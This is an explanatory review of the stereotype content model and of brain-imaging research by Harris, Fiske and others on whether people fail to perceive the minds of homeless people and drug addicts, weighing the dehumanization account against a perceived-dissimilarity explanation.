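# Neural signatures of dehumanization and the stereotype content model

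## The stereotype content model and what a brain scan measures

In social psychology, dehumanization means perceiving or treating people as less than fully human. *Dehumanizing the Lowest of the Low*, a 2006 paper by the Princeton University psychologists Lasana Harris and Susan Fiske, reported that photographs of most social groups activated a brain region that usually responds when people think about people, but photographs of homeless people and drug addicts did not significantly activate it. Harris and Fiske took this as evidence that viewers may perceive such groups as less than human. Their interpretation depends on a theory of stereotypes, which identifies the groups, and on a view of what that brain region does.

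### Warmth, competence and the four quadrants

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists treated prejudice as a single thing, a general dislike of a group. Gordon Allport's classic 1954 definition described it as an antipathy toward people because of the category they belong to. But Allport also noticed that stereotypes differ in content. In the America of his day, one stereotype cast Black people as lazy and another cast Jewish people as overly ambitious. In 2002, Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues organized such differences into the stereotype content model in *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content*.

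The model starts from the idea that a person meeting strangers needs to know whether they mean well or ill and whether they can act on it. Warmth is how well-meaning a group seems, and competence is how able it seems to carry out its intentions. A later review, *Warmth and Competence as Universal Dimensions of Social Perception* (Cuddy, Fiske and Glick, 2008), includes friendliness, sincerity and trustworthiness under warmth, and skill, intelligence and confidence under competence. It also traces the two dimensions back to research on impressions of individuals. In 1946 Solomon Asch gave people a list of traits describing a capable person, whom they thought wise if the list included "warm" and sly if it included "cold". Decades later Bogdan Wojciszke and his colleagues found that the two dimensions account for about 82 per cent of the variation in people's overall impressions of others they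 know well.

According to Fiske and colleagues, both judgments follow from a group's position in society. People judge competence by status, because they tend to assume that those with good jobs and money earned them by ability. They judge warmth by competition, attributing bad intentions to a group whose goals seem to conflict with their own and good intentions to a group whose goals do not. In this broad sense of competition, someone who regards welfare recipients as a drain on public money sees them as competing for resources, even though they have little power and threaten nobody's job. A group at the bottom of society can therefore be judged low in both warmth and competence.

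Fiske and colleagues tested this with surveys of nine American samples, including students in Massachusetts and Colorado, working adults, and residents of a Chicago retirement home. For the main surveys, they first asked people to name the groups society sorts people into. Other participants then rated groups on five-point scales for warmth, competence, status and competition. The researchers wanted to measure shared stereotypes and hoped to discourage polite answers, so they asked how American society views each group and told participants that their personal beliefs were of no interest.

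In the three surveys with the longest lists of groups, the correlation between a group's average status and its average competence was .97 or .98, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation between competition and warmth was weaker and negative, as the model predicts, ranging from −.53 to −.68. Both correlations were weaker within individual participants' answers, where the average correlation between competition and warmth ranged from −.11 to −.31. *Stereotypes of Social Groups in Mainland China* (Ji, Yang and colleagues, 2021) later found the same two relationships across 41 groups, with correlations of .81 and −.77.

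The model has four quadrants, which combine high or low warmth with high or low competence. In one of the 2002 surveys, 148 students rated social groups on both traits. Rich people, professionals, Asians and Jews were among the groups that scored high on competence (an average of 4.29 out of 5) and lower on warmth (3.23). Elderly and disabled people had the opposite profile, with 2.28 for competence and 3.73 for warmth. Middle-class people, Christians, Whites, women and students scored nearly 3.8 on both. Homeless people, poor people and welfare recipients scored lowest on both, with 1.97 for competence and 2.42 for warmth. A fifth cluster, which included blue-collar workers and gay men, fell in the middle and belonged to no quadrant.

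"Low" is therefore relative. Participants rated the low-low groups, which are stereotyped as low on both dimensions, less warm than any other cluster in the survey, but still somewhat higher on warmth than on competence. The 2002 lists did not include drug addicts, the other group in the 2006 photographs. They did include drug dealers, who scored so low on warmth (1.45) that the researchers set them aside as an outlier. In China, Ji and colleagues did ask about drug addicts, who fell in the low-low cluster with beggars, criminals and the unemployed.

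### Why disgust stands apart

In the theory, each quadrant has its own emotion, which depends on how the group's position compares with one's own and who seems responsible for that position. People feel pride or admiration toward a successful group that they count as their own or as an ally, and envy toward a successful rival. They feel pity toward a group that could not help its misfortune, and contempt and disgust toward one that seems to have brought misfortune on itself at other people's expense.

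Fiske and colleagues asked 55 students how strongly society feels various emotions toward the same groups. Envy was highest for the competent but cold groups, and pity for the warm but incompetent ones. Contempt was highest for the low-low groups, at 2.50 on a five-point scale, while no other cluster reached 2. These groups also received considerable pity (3.39), which the researchers had not predicted. The contempt scale combined eight feelings, including anger, resentment, shame and disgust. By 2006, Harris and Fiske were using "disgust" to name the whole low-low quadrant.

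Harris and Fiske had a theoretical reason to focus on disgust. Pride, envy and pity all need another person, present or implied. Someone who looks with envy at a sports car envies its owner. Disgust can be a response to an object alone, such as an overflowing toilet. If the main feeling toward a group is one that people also have toward filth, they can feel it without considering a mind. Harris and Fiske inferred that disgust can make people functionally equivalent to objects, and that dehumanization should appear in the quadrant for groups seen as low in both warmth and competence. People may resent the rich and patronize the elderly, but envy and pity still involve thinking of them as people.

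*The BIAS Map* (Cuddy, Fiske and Glick, 2007) extends the theory by adding a set of typical behaviours to each quadrant. BIAS stands for "behaviors from intergroup affect and stereotypes". The paper distinguishes active behaviour, which takes deliberate effort, from passive behaviour, which takes little, and either kind can help or harm. Assisting or protecting a group is active help, and attacking it is active harm. Going along with a group because it is convenient is passive help, and excluding or ignoring it is passive harm.

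Warmth governs the active behaviours, because other people's intentions call for a quick response. Competence governs the passive ones, because people seek out those who have something to offer and overlook those who do not. A group low on both should therefore face both attack and neglect. Groups high on one dimension and low on the other receive mixed treatment. Families and institutions may fuss over an elderly person one day and ignore her the next. Customers may use an immigrant's shop for years and loot it when order breaks down.

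| Stereotype | Perceived position | Groups in US samples | Emotion | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and competent | High status, not competitive | Middle-class people, students | Pride, admiration | Active and passive help |
| Competent, not warm | High status, competitive | Rich people, professionals | Envy | Passive help, active harm |
| Warm, not competent | Low status, not competitive | Elderly people, disabled people | Pity | Active help, passive harm |
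| Neither warm nor competent | Low status, competitive | Homeless people, welfare recipients | Disgust, contempt | Active and passive harm |

The main evidence for the behaviours is a telephone survey of 571 American adults, which Cuddy and colleagues describe in their 2008 review. Participants rated how Americans perceive and treat 20 groups. Across groups, warmth correlated at .73 with active help, competence at .77 with passive help, and contempt at .93 with active harm. On the whole, emotions predicted behaviour better than stereotypes did. The survey measured what people believe Americans do to these groups, so it is only indirect evidence of actual harm. Two experiments with an invented immigrant group supported the same pattern. When the researchers changed the group's supposed warmth or competence, or the emotion it was said to arouse, participants expected different behaviour toward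 it.

### Three meanings of dehumanization

Psychologists use the word "dehumanization" for at least three things, which a person might show separately.

Infrahumanization is the mildest form of dehumanization. In *The emotional side of prejudice*, Leyens, Paladino and colleagues (2000) noted that people regard some emotions, such as hope, love and resentment, as uniquely human, and others, such as joy, surprise, fear and anger, as shared with animals. They called the uniquely human ones secondary emotions, and proposed that people associate them especially with their own group and may even deny them to others. Researchers can test for this by asking participants which emotions from a list the members of a group feel. Participants may not realize that their answers bear on the group's humanity, since they are never asked about it directly. The bias applies to outgroups in general, not only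 to despised ones.

In blatant dehumanization, a person openly states, or marks on a scale, that a group is less human or less evolved than others. Researchers measure it by asking people directly, so the answers reflect both what people think and what they are willing to say.

Harris and Fiske use the term "dehumanized perception" for a failure to think about someone's mind at all. For example, a commuter steps around a man sleeping in a doorway without thinking about what the man wants, fears or remembers. If asked, the commuter would say the man has thoughts and feelings. He might also rate homeless people as fully human and credit them with hope and resentment. But as he passes the man, he does not engage in spontaneous mind perception, which means treating something as having thoughts, feelings or intentions without being prompted by a question or task.

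A questionnaire about a person's mind makes the respondent think about that mind, so it can hide a failure to do so spontaneously. Harris and Fiske also worried that people shade their answers to look decent. A brain scan offered a possible way around both problems, because the researchers could show a photograph, ask only what emotion it aroused, and look for signs that the participant was thinking about the person without being asked to.

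### How functional magnetic resonance imaging works

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. When neurons become more active, nearby blood vessels widen and deliver more oxygen than the cells use. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, has different magnetic properties with and without it, so the surplus of oxygen-rich blood slightly raises the scanner's signal. This blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal usually peaks about five seconds after the event that triggered the neural activity.

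Harris and Fiske's scanner took a picture of the whole brain every two seconds. Each picture was made up of small blocks called voxels, which were about three millimetres across and each covered hundreds of thousands of neurons. Software then aligned every participant's brain with a standard one, so that a given set of coordinates referred to roughly the same place in everybody.

The level of the signal in a voxel means little on its own because it drifts during a session and differs between people and between parts of the brain. Researchers therefore compare the signal under two conditions, and this comparison is called a contrast. In the 2006 experiment, a participant looked at a photograph for six seconds, took two seconds to choose an emotion, and then watched a small cross on a black screen for twelve seconds. The cross gave participants a place to rest their eyes while they had very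 little to think about. For each type of photograph, the researchers estimated the signal during the photograph and subtracted the signal during the cross. A positive result means that the voxel was more active during the photographs than during the cross.

Harris and Fiske also compared each quadrant with the other three. For the disgust quadrant the sum is

3 × disgust − pride − envy − pity,

where each word stands for the estimated response to that type of photograph. The sum is zero if the response to the disgust groups equals the average response to the rest, and negative if it is smaller. This comparison answers a different question from the contrast with the cross. A region might respond less to homeless people than to other groups and still respond to them more than to a cross on a black screen.

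Any such difference could be noise, so researchers set a significance threshold. For each voxel they take the difference between the two conditions in every participant and compute

t = average difference ÷ (standard deviation of the differences ÷ √n),

where n is the number of participants. A large t means that the difference is big compared with how much it varies from person to person. Harris and Fiske set their threshold at .01, which means that if there were no real difference, a result this extreme would turn up in a given voxel less than one time in a hundred. With the ten participants who saw photographs of people, t has to exceed about 3.25 in a two-sided test. Voxels that pass appear in colour on the published brain images, and the others stay grey. "No significant activation" means that the voxels in a region fell short of the threshold. Their measured response may be zero, or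 it may be positive and too small or too uneven to pass.

A region of interest is a set of voxels that researchers select for closer measurement. They can base the choice on anatomy, an earlier study or the data they are analysing. Harris and Fiske used their own data. They took the voxels at the front of the brain that had passed the threshold for the pride, envy or pity groups, then estimated how strongly those voxels responded to each of the four quadrants. This gives a response size for every condition, including one in which no voxels passed the threshold.

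### The social-cognition network and the medial prefrontal cortex

Several brain regions are often active when people think about minds, and neuroscientists group them as a social-cognition network. The medial prefrontal cortex, or mPFC, lies on the inner surface of the front of the brain, where the two halves face each other. The temporoparietal junction is further back, above and behind the ear, and often responds when people work out what somebody else believes. The superior temporal sulcus, a long groove in the side of the brain, runs near it. Summarizing this research in *The good, the bad, and the in-between*, Delplanque and Van Overwalle (2026) connect the rear part of the groove with recognizing human movement and making sense of other people's actions and intentions. They connect the mPFC with knowledge of personality traits, of oneself and of other individuals, and with stereotypes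 of groups.

Harris and Fiske concentrated on the mPFC because by 2006 a variety of experiments with little else in common had found that its activity rose when participants thought about people. It was more active when participants formed impressions of people than of objects, and when they considered personal moral dilemmas rather than impersonal ones. It also responded when they inferred someone's lasting dispositions, worked out another person's thoughts, thought about themselves, or played games in which they had to trust or second-guess each other. In one experiment, it responded when participants mentally found their way through a network of people, as opposed to a physical space.

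From this record, Harris and Fiske took the mPFC as an index of social cognition that becomes active whenever people think about a person, whether themselves or someone else. They added in a footnote that they did not assume this was the region's only function, and that evidence on its exact functions was still coming in. They claimed that the region is reliably more active when someone thinks about people than when they think about objects.

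If thinking about a person always activates the mPFC, then a participant whose mPFC does not respond to a photograph of someone is probably not thinking about that person. This is a reverse inference, meaning that it infers a mental process from the activity or inactivity of a brain region. Combined with the stereotype content model, it predicts that photographs of middle-class, rich, elderly and disabled people should all activate the mPFC, whatever mixture of liking and respect those groups receive. Photographs of homeless people and drug addicts should not, and the response to them might be no greater than the response to disgusting objects.

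## The case that the lowest-ranked groups are not spontaneously seen as having minds

Harris and Fiske tested this prediction in two scanning experiments, published together in 2006. Ten Princeton undergraduates looked at photographs of people, and twelve others looked at photographs of objects. Over the next five years, Harris, Fiske and their colleagues explored the same idea by changing the question participants answered in the scanner, counting the verbs people used to describe a stranger's day, and asking whose lives people would sacrifice to save others. They argue that people often look at members of low-low groups without thinking about what goes on in their minds, and that this may make it easier to harm them.

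### The 2006 experiments

For the experiment on people, Harris and Fiske needed photographs that would each arouse only one of four emotions: pride, envy, pity or disgust. They had 254 undergraduates rate how strongly pictures from a pool of 80 made them feel each emotion. Each student saw about a third of the pool. A picture stayed in the set only if its predicted emotion clearly exceeded the other three. The students also rated the remaining pictures for visual complexity, arousal, aesthetic appeal, picture quality and intensity of expression, to check whether one quadrant's photographs were duller or more striking than the rest. The disgust photographs differed from the others only in visual complexity. The final set had 48 colour photographs of eight groups, two groups for each quadrant.

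In the scanner, participants chose which of the four emotions each photograph made them feel, so any thought they had about the pictured person's mind would be spontaneous. They chose the emotion predicted by the pretest between 52 and 83 per cent of the time, depending on the quadrant, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

The mPFC responded more to the pride, envy and pity groups than to the cross on the black screen. For homeless people and drug addicts, no voxels in the region passed the threshold. Their photographs did activate the left insula, which earlier experiments had linked to disgust, and the right amygdala, which often responds to frightening or otherwise arousing things. Harris and Fiske considered this pattern consistent with disgust.

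The other groups activated the same parts of the insula and amygdala when compared with the cross, so the difference was one of degree. When Harris and Fiske compared each quadrant with the average of the other three, only the low-low groups produced extra activity in the amygdala, while both the low-low and envied groups produced extra activity in the insula.

The same comparison was less decisive for the mPFC, because neither the low-low groups nor elderly and disabled people produced more activity there than the other groups did. Harris and Fiske therefore combined it with the comparison against the fixation cross, in which elderly and disabled people activated the region but homeless people and drug addicts did not.

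Harris and Fiske's results count against the idea that the mPFC responds less to any group the viewer does not belong to. Photographs of elderly people and business professionals activated it, though few of the participants can have belonged to either group. Harris and Fiske also pointed to earlier experiments in which Black faces produced significant mPFC activity in White participants who were judging the age of people in photographs.

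The experiment on objects tested a different explanation, that the mPFC was responding to emotions rather than to people. If pride, envy and pity each activate it regardless of cause, and disgust does not, the missing response to the lowest-ranked groups would show only that participants felt disgusted. Harris and Fiske used the same pretest to find eight pictures of objects that arouse the four emotions. Each participant saw every picture three times and again chose an emotion. If the emotions were responsible, a space shuttle should have activated the mPFC as Olympic athletes did, and a cemetery as elderly people did.

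The objects did not activate the medial prefrontal cortex, apart from in a cluster of five voxels that responded to the envied ones, a stack of money and a sports car. Harris and Fiske learned from talking to participants afterwards that people envied only the implied owner of an object. They could therefore treat the exception as support for their account, since the objects that activated the region were the ones that brought a person to mind.

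| Emotion | Groups | mPFC response to groups | Objects | mPFC response to objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pride | Middle-class Americans, American Olympic athletes | t = 3.48, 29 voxels | Space shuttle, Princeton tiger statue | None above threshold |
| Envy | Rich people, business professionals | t = 4.89, 427 voxels | Stack of money, sports car | t = 3.13, 5 voxels |
| Pity | Elderly people, disabled people | t = 4.40, 31 voxels | Cemetery, collapsed building | None above threshold |
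| Disgust | Homeless people, drug addicts | None above threshold | Overflowing toilet, vomit | None above threshold |

The object experiment makes it unlikely that pride or pity alone drives mPFC activity. It is less informative about disgust, because there is no reason to expect a disgusting object such as a toilet to activate a region that responds to people. But in this region, photographs of homeless people and drug addicts gave the same result as photographs of a toilet and vomit, as Harris and Fiske had predicted.

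### A default that a question can change

The missing response might mean that participants could not think about the minds of the people in these photographs, or only that they did not do so without a reason. In *Social groups that elicit disgust are differentially processed in mPFC* (2007), Harris and Fiske gave participants a reason. Participants in the scanner looked at photographs of people and either estimated the person's age, which can be guessed from hair and skin, or judged the person's food preferences, which requires treating the person as someone with likes and dislikes.

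Earlier research on race used a similar method. *How clinicians make (or avoid) moral judgments of patients* recounts that White Americans showed an automatic amygdala response to Black faces, but that the response disappeared when they had to guess whether the person liked a particular vegetable.

Harris and Fiske again found less mPFC activity for groups that arouse disgust than for other groups, and more activity during the food judgments than during the age judgments. *Dehumanized Perception* (2011) reports that this increase occurred for the low-low groups themselves and extended to the superior temporal sulcus, another part of the social-cognition network.

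They describe the reduced response as a default because it changed when the question changed. A new question should have made no difference if people were unable to see a homeless man as having a mind, or if the photographs lacked a cue the brain needs. Similarly, a commuter who steps around a man in a doorway would have to think about what the man likes if a friend asked whether the man would prefer tea or coffee.

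Harris and Fiske also found that the type of judgment required by the food question activated a different brain area for groups that arouse disgust than for groups that arouse pity, envy or pride. So asking about someone's preferences can increase activity without producing the response that members of other groups evoke.

Harris and Fiske also cite a 2007 experiment as evidence that the default holds across different pictures and tasks. In *Regions of the MPFC differentially tuned to social and nonsocial affective evaluation*, Harris, McClure and colleagues showed participants pictures of positive and negative people and objects. Participants judged either whether each picture was positive or negative, or whether it showed a person. A forward part of the mPFC responded more to positive people than to negative people, but no more to positive objects than to negative ones. The difference between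 people appeared in both tasks, including when participants were deciding whether a picture showed a person. But because the experiment compared positive with negative people, a general tendency to think less about people one dislikes would produce the same result.

In a talk at the 2009 meeting of the Social and Affective Neuroscience Society (SANS), Fiske gave a reason why people might not spontaneously see the lowest-ranked groups as having minds. She said people who seem low in both warmth and competence appear to have nothing to offer, so perceivers have no need to work out what any one of them is like. Fiske called this avoidance-related dehumanization. It fits her older continuum model of impression formation, in which a perceiver may treat someone mainly as a member of a category, mainly as an individual, or somewhere in between.

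Harris has since applied the idea well beyond despised groups. In *Invisible Mind* (2017), Harris argues that people can turn social cognition on or off, which would explain how someone can take part in a massacre and then tenderly hold a baby. Social Science Space's *Seeing others as fully human* (2015), a summary of an article by Harris on public policy, gives more ordinary examples. A lender who approves a mortgage the buyer cannot afford thinks about the commission and ignores the buyer's coming distress. Doctors and nurses may stop thinking about a patient's suffering so they can do their work. On this view, it is normal to overlook someone's mind when there is a reason to, and doing so does not require hatred.

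However, a switch is probably too simple a picture, because the commuter knows that he is stepping around a man. To explain this, Vaes, Dapor and colleagues (2026), in *A Process Account of Dehumanization*, divide mind perception into two stages. People first detect whether something might have a mind, which is an all-or-nothing judgment. They then attribute thoughts and feelings to it by degrees, and dehumanization occurs at this second stage.

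Vaes and colleagues support the distinction with four experiments that used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp and can track changes within a fraction of a second. Participants watched a series of human faces with an occasional doll-like face among them. About 170 milliseconds after a face appeared, the signal differed between humans and dolls, whichever group the faces belonged to. A later signal, between 250 and 500 milliseconds, usually grows when something stands out from what came before. In almost all the experiments, a doll-like face produced a smaller increase when the faces belonged to an outgroup, as if the difference between a doll and a person mattered less for that group.

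These experiments compared ingroups with outgroups and did not single out groups seen as low in both warmth and competence, so they are better evidence for the two stages than for Harris and Fiske's claim about homeless people. But they show how the claim could be true of viewers who never mistake a person for a thing. Fiske had described a similar sequence in *From dehumanization and objectification to rehumanization* (2009), in which people first categorize someone as human and assume they have a mind, and only then distinguish groups by warmth and competence.

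### Describing a day in someone's life

By 2011, Harris and Fiske had several scanning experiments with consistent results, but they acknowledged that these did not show a failure to think about anyone's mind. They therefore looked for evidence of that failure outside brain scans.

Each of 119 undergraduates received a photograph and 15 lines on which to describe a day in the life of the person in it. Each student wrote about only one quadrant of the stereotype content model. The photographs showed a female college student or a male firefighter for pride, a businesswoman or a rich man for envy, an elderly man or a disabled woman for pity, and a homeless woman or a man addicted to drugs for disgust. The students were free to mention thoughts or feelings but were not asked to.

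Two raters then sorted the words using an existing scheme based on how much a word interprets what someone does. In Harris and Fiske's example, "drink" is a descriptive-action verb, while "guzzle" is an interpretive-action verb because it interprets the action as well as describing it. "Quench" is a mental-state verb because it refers to the drinker's internal state, and "thirsty" is an adjective that describes the person. If people do not think about someone's mind, they should use fewer mental-state verbs, but their use of the other types of word need not change.

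As predicted, students used fewer mental-state verbs for the homeless woman and the addicted man than for the people in the other three quadrants (t(86.22) = 2.52, p < .02). They did not write less about these two people overall, and they used about as many adjectives and other types of verbs. None of the other quadrants differed from the rest in how often students used mental-state verbs.

This is the most direct evidence for the claim, since it does not depend on what any brain region does. Its weakness is that the lives being imagined differ. A student who imagines a homeless woman's day may think first of her finding food and somewhere to sleep, and may know too little about her to imagine more. The student would then use fewer mental-state verbs even after wondering what the woman was feeling.

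After writing, the students rated the same person on seven-point scales. They rated the low-low targets as less warm, competent, intelligent, articulate, similar to themselves and familiar than the other targets. They also found it harder to attribute a mind to the low-low targets, t(115) = −2.26, and to infer what they were like as people, t(115) = −3.10. They thought these people had more ups and downs in life. They also rated them as slightly less typically human, but this difference was not significant (p = .09).

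Students did not rate the low-low targets lower on self-awareness or the capacity for complex emotions, or higher on responsibility for their situation or control over it. Harris and Fiske concluded from the result on emotions that dehumanized perception is separate from infrahumanization, in which people deny complex emotions to an outgroup.

Students who credit a homeless woman with self-awareness evidently think she has a mind, but this does not contradict Harris and Fiske's claim, which is about what people do without a prompt. A rating scale is a prompt, and these students had also just spent several minutes imagining the person's day. The two results together fit the idea that people believe homeless people have minds but seldom think about them. They would also fit if students simply knew less about such lives, which the lower ratings for familiarity and similarity leave possible.

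Harris and Fiske followed this with another scanning experiment to find which brain regions tracked the ratings that had set the low-low targets apart. Twenty undergraduates looked at 60 photographs, 15 from each quadrant, for half a second each, with no other task. Afterwards they rated every photograph on ten scales. For each scale, the researchers searched for voxels whose activity rose or fell with each participant's own ratings across the photographs.

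Activity in the right anterior insula rose as ratings of warmth fell, t(19) = −4.31, which fits the idea that cold groups arouse disgust. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region behind the mPFC that researchers associate with resolving conflicts between responses, rose as the people in the photographs seemed less typically human. Harris and Fiske suggested that participants might feel a conflict because they know these people are human.

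The scale closest to mind perception measured how easy it was to get into the person's head. Higher ratings were associated with more activity in the right superior temporal sulcus, t(19) = 4.00, and in the parahippocampal gyrus, a region near the memory system. Activity in the mPFC was not associated with ratings on this or any other scale.

This fits poorly with an argument that began with the mPFC. Harris and Fiske could reply that the superior temporal sulcus belongs to the same network, and that this kind of analysis finds only regions whose activity changes gradually with the ratings. It might miss a region that responds about equally to most people and hardly at all to a few. Still, the experiment shifts the evidence from one region to a network and gives no independent reason to think that the mPFC tracks how readily people imagine a mind.

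### Whose lives people will sacrifice

The practical importance of the claim depends on a link to behaviour. Cikara, Farnsworth and colleagues, including Harris and Fiske, looked for one in *On the wrong side of the trolley track* (2010). They used a version of the trolley problem, a moral dilemma in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone causes the death of one other person. They varied the social groups of the victim and the people saved, and asked how morally acceptable the sacrifice was.

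Participants found it most acceptable to save people from groups that seem both warm and competent, such as Americans. They found it most acceptable to sacrifice, and least acceptable to save, people from groups that seem low in both warmth and competence, such as homeless people. Each dilemma traded one life for five, so participants' judgments depended on more than the number of lives at stake.

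The researchers also scanned participants' brains. When the dilemma was to sacrifice a low-low person to save members of the ingroup, activity increased in frontal regions often involved in difficult trade-offs, including part of the mPFC and the anterior cingulate cortex. Participants also rated these sacrifices as more acceptable. Cikara and colleagues proposed that participants felt a general aversion to killing one person to save others, but overrode it when they saw the victim as worth little and the people saved as worth a lot.

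This supports the claim that people give low-low groups less moral protection, but it fits less easily with the idea that people see them as objects. People would not have to overcome an aversion to destroying a chair to save five lives. Participants seem to have recognized that they were condemning a person and decided that the death was acceptable. The dilemmas don't show whether they ignored the victim's mind or considered it and gave the victim's life less weight.

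### The argument in five steps

Harris and Fiske's argument can be divided into five steps, and they are more confident of some than of others.

1. When people think about a person, their mPFC becomes more active. Harris and Fiske state this firmly, with the one reservation that the region may have other functions too.

2. The mPFC responds less to photographs of low-low groups than to photographs of other people. Harris and Fiske's wording varies here. In 2006 they reported no significant activity, but in their discussion they called this a "relative lack", and they noted that the voxels that responded to the other groups showed a smaller effect for the low-low groups. In a later chapter, *Perceiving Humanity or Not*, they wrote that the region is "not as active" for these groups. Other researchers have repeated both versions. Delplanque and Van Overwalle write that the disgust category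 failed to evoke a response, and Vaes and colleagues that the response was reduced. The argument needs only the weaker version, though a weaker response is also weaker evidence that nobody was thinking about a mind.

3. People therefore often fail to think spontaneously about the minds of people in low-low groups. This is the step that Harris and Fiske hedge most openly. They write that reduced activity "may indicate" dehumanized perception, and they ran the experiment on verbs because the scans could not establish it. That experiment showed that people refer to these minds less often, which is a difference of degree. The experiment on food preferences adds that the failure, if it occurs, is reversible.

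4. Thinking about someone's mind is what brings moral rules into play. According to Harris and Fiske, to perceive a person is to accept that certain norms govern how one treats them, and breaking those norms leads to guilt unless one no longer sees the victim as human. They present this as theory, with almost no qualification, although none of these experiments tested it.

5. People who do not consider a victim's mind can therefore harm the victim more easily. Harris and Fiske are cautious again here. They put a question mark in the subtitle of the 2011 paper, *A Psychological Means to Facilitate Atrocities, Torture, and Genocide?*, and they write that inhumane behaviour "perhaps" becomes permissible. In 2006 they had said that such evidence could begin to help explain atrocities if other studies replicated and extended it. Their historical examples are the propaganda that called Tutsi people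 cockroaches in Rwanda and Hitler's description of Jews as vermin. Both are examples of blatant dehumanization. A person who repeats such a slogan has given the group a good deal of thought, unlike the commuter who passes a man in a doorway.

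## The case that the scans show perceived dissimilarity, not denied humanity

The undergraduates in Harris and Fiske's scanner probably saw homeless people and drug addicts as very unlike themselves. Part of the mPFC seems to respond more to people who resemble the viewer. The weak response to these two groups may therefore reflect how different they seemed. A viewer can find someone very different and still consider that person's mind.

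### Thinking about someone unlike oneself

Mitchell, Macrae and Banaji (2006), in *Dissociable Medial Prefrontal Contributions to Judgments of Similar and Dissimilar Others*, studied how people guess what others think. One method, which psychologists call simulation, is to imagine what one would think oneself. Simulation works only if the other person is fairly similar, so Mitchell and colleagues expected people to think about dissimilar others differently, using another part of the medial prefrontal cortex (mPFC). Earlier experiments had linked the ventral (lower) part to thinking about oneself, while most tasks involving other people's minds had activated the dorsal (upper) part.

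Fifteen students from the Boston area read about two strangers. One was a liberal with the interests of a typical student at a liberal arts college in the Northeast. The other was a fundamentalist Christian at a Midwestern university who went to Republican events. In the scanner, the students judged how likely each stranger was to hold various opinions or preferences, such as enjoying a roommate from another country, and also answered for themselves. Afterwards they took an Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words and pictures when two categories share a key. A student who identifies with the liberal should be faster when the liberal's photograph shares a key with "me" and "mine".

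The ventral part responded more to the stranger with whom a student identified. Its signal rose by 0.18 per cent for this similar stranger and fell 0.11 per cent below the baseline for the dissimilar one. The dorsal part responded more to the dissimilar stranger, with its signal rising by 0.82 per cent, compared with 0.57 per cent for the similar one.

That last number is a problem for Harris and Fiske's inference. The students were guessing the dissimilar stranger's opinions, so they were thinking about a mind, yet on average the ventral mPFC did not respond. Harris and Fiske's 2006 result also came from low in the mPFC. Its peak was 2 mm below the standard horizontal plane used for brain coordinates, while Mitchell and colleagues' ventral peak was 9 mm above the plane and their dorsal peak was 42 mm above it. The match with the ventral peak is loose, however, because the two locations are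 about three centimetres apart, on opposite sides of the midline.

Mitchell and colleagues also had trouble separating similarity from liking. The students had more positive associations with the stranger they identified with, and ventral activity correlated about as strongly with these associations (.58) as with similarity (.54). Dorsal activity rose as similarity fell (−.72) but did not correlate significantly with liking, so the researchers favoured similarity as the explanation.

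Later research supports a role for similarity. Schurz, Kogler and colleagues (2015), in *Differentiating Self-Projection from Simulation during Mentalizing*, asked 24 Austrian students to predict which of two colours another person would prefer. The ventral mPFC and the precuneus, a region towards the back of the brain's inner surface, responded more when that person was a student of the same sex than when it was a retiree of the opposite sex.

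*Clan mentality* (2010) sets out the alternative that some of these regions respond to how close someone is to us. The review *On the Role of the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex in Self-Processing* notes that the ventral mPFC responds more to friends than to strangers. Closeness explains the 2006 result less well, since the rich people and athletes in the photographs were presumably strangers too.

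### Ten groups on four scales

In *Denying Humanity* (2018), Bruneau, Jacoby and colleagues compared judgments of humanity and similarity in the same participants. They mainly wanted to know whether people who openly rate a group as less human are expressing more than dislike. In earlier surveys, ratings of dehumanization and dislike had correlated at .5 to .6. But the experiment also addressed how to tell dehumanization from perceived dissimilarity, a question they note Harris and Fiske had left to future research.

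Twenty-four adults from the Boston area rated Americans, Europeans, surgeons, Muslims, Roma (whom the study called Gypsies), homeless people, toddlers, robots, puppies and rats on four scales. For each rating, they saw a group's name above a scale and had six seconds to move an arrow to a point between 0 and 20. The humanity scale was based on the "Ascent of Man" drawing, in which an ape-like figure becomes an upright human. The liking scale was a thermometer, and the other two scales measured how similar participants felt to the group and how varied they thought its members were. Most participants rated every group eight times on every scale.

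| Group | Humanity | Liking | Similarity to self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeons | 18.4 | 14.4 | 8.1 |
| Americans | 17.9 | 15.0 | 15.5 |
| Muslims | 16.7 | 12.1 | 7.4 |
| Homeless people | 15.8 | 10.0 | 6.6 |
| Toddlers | 11.4 | 10.2 | 5.2 |
| Puppies | 6.4 | 15.5 | 7.0 |
| Rats | 4.0 | 5.4 | 2.9 |

The researchers could have subtracted brain activity during one type of rating from activity during another. But the humanity scale showed human bodies and the other scales showed simpler shapes, so the pictures alone might have produced a difference. Like Harris and Fiske in 2011, they looked instead for activity that rises or falls with the ratings on a single scale, which is called parametric analysis. For each voxel, they estimated

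signal = a + b × (rating − average rating),

where a is the average response during that scale and b is the change in signal for each additional point. If b is reliably above or below zero across participants, the voxel's activity tracks the rating. On the humanity scale, a voxel with a negative b would be most active for rats and least active for surgeons.

Four regions became more active as humanity ratings fell: the left inferior frontal cortex (t = 7.00), two areas further back in the left inferior parietal cortex (t = 6.79 and 5.21), and the precuneus (t = 4.82). Activity in the posterior cingulate cortex, near the precuneus, rose with liking (t = 5.96). All five results remained significant after correction for the number of voxels tested.

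No region's activity tracked similarity ratings at that standard. When Bruneau and colleagues relaxed the threshold to .001 without the correction, they found one cluster of 39 voxels in the ventral mPFC where activity rose with similarity (t = 4.09). At .001, a scan of 40,000 voxels would produce about 40 false positives even if no activity were related to similarity, although they would seldom form a cluster this large. The cluster was less than a centimetre from Harris and Fiske's 2006 peak, and its activity did not track humanity ratings. Bruneau and colleagues concluded that the 2006 response might be related to dissimilarity and did not correspond to a deliberate judgment that a group is less than human.

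### Dehumanization and dislike

The experiment's clearest result is that humanity ratings and liking ratings followed activity in different brain regions, a pattern neuroscientists call a double dissociation. Activity in the left inferior frontal cortex followed humanity ratings much more closely than liking ratings, while activity in the posterior cingulate cortex followed liking more closely than humanity. The posterior cingulate result makes it harder to argue, as a sceptic could from the frontal result alone, that dehumanization is just strong dislike, which the humanity scale happened to measure better.

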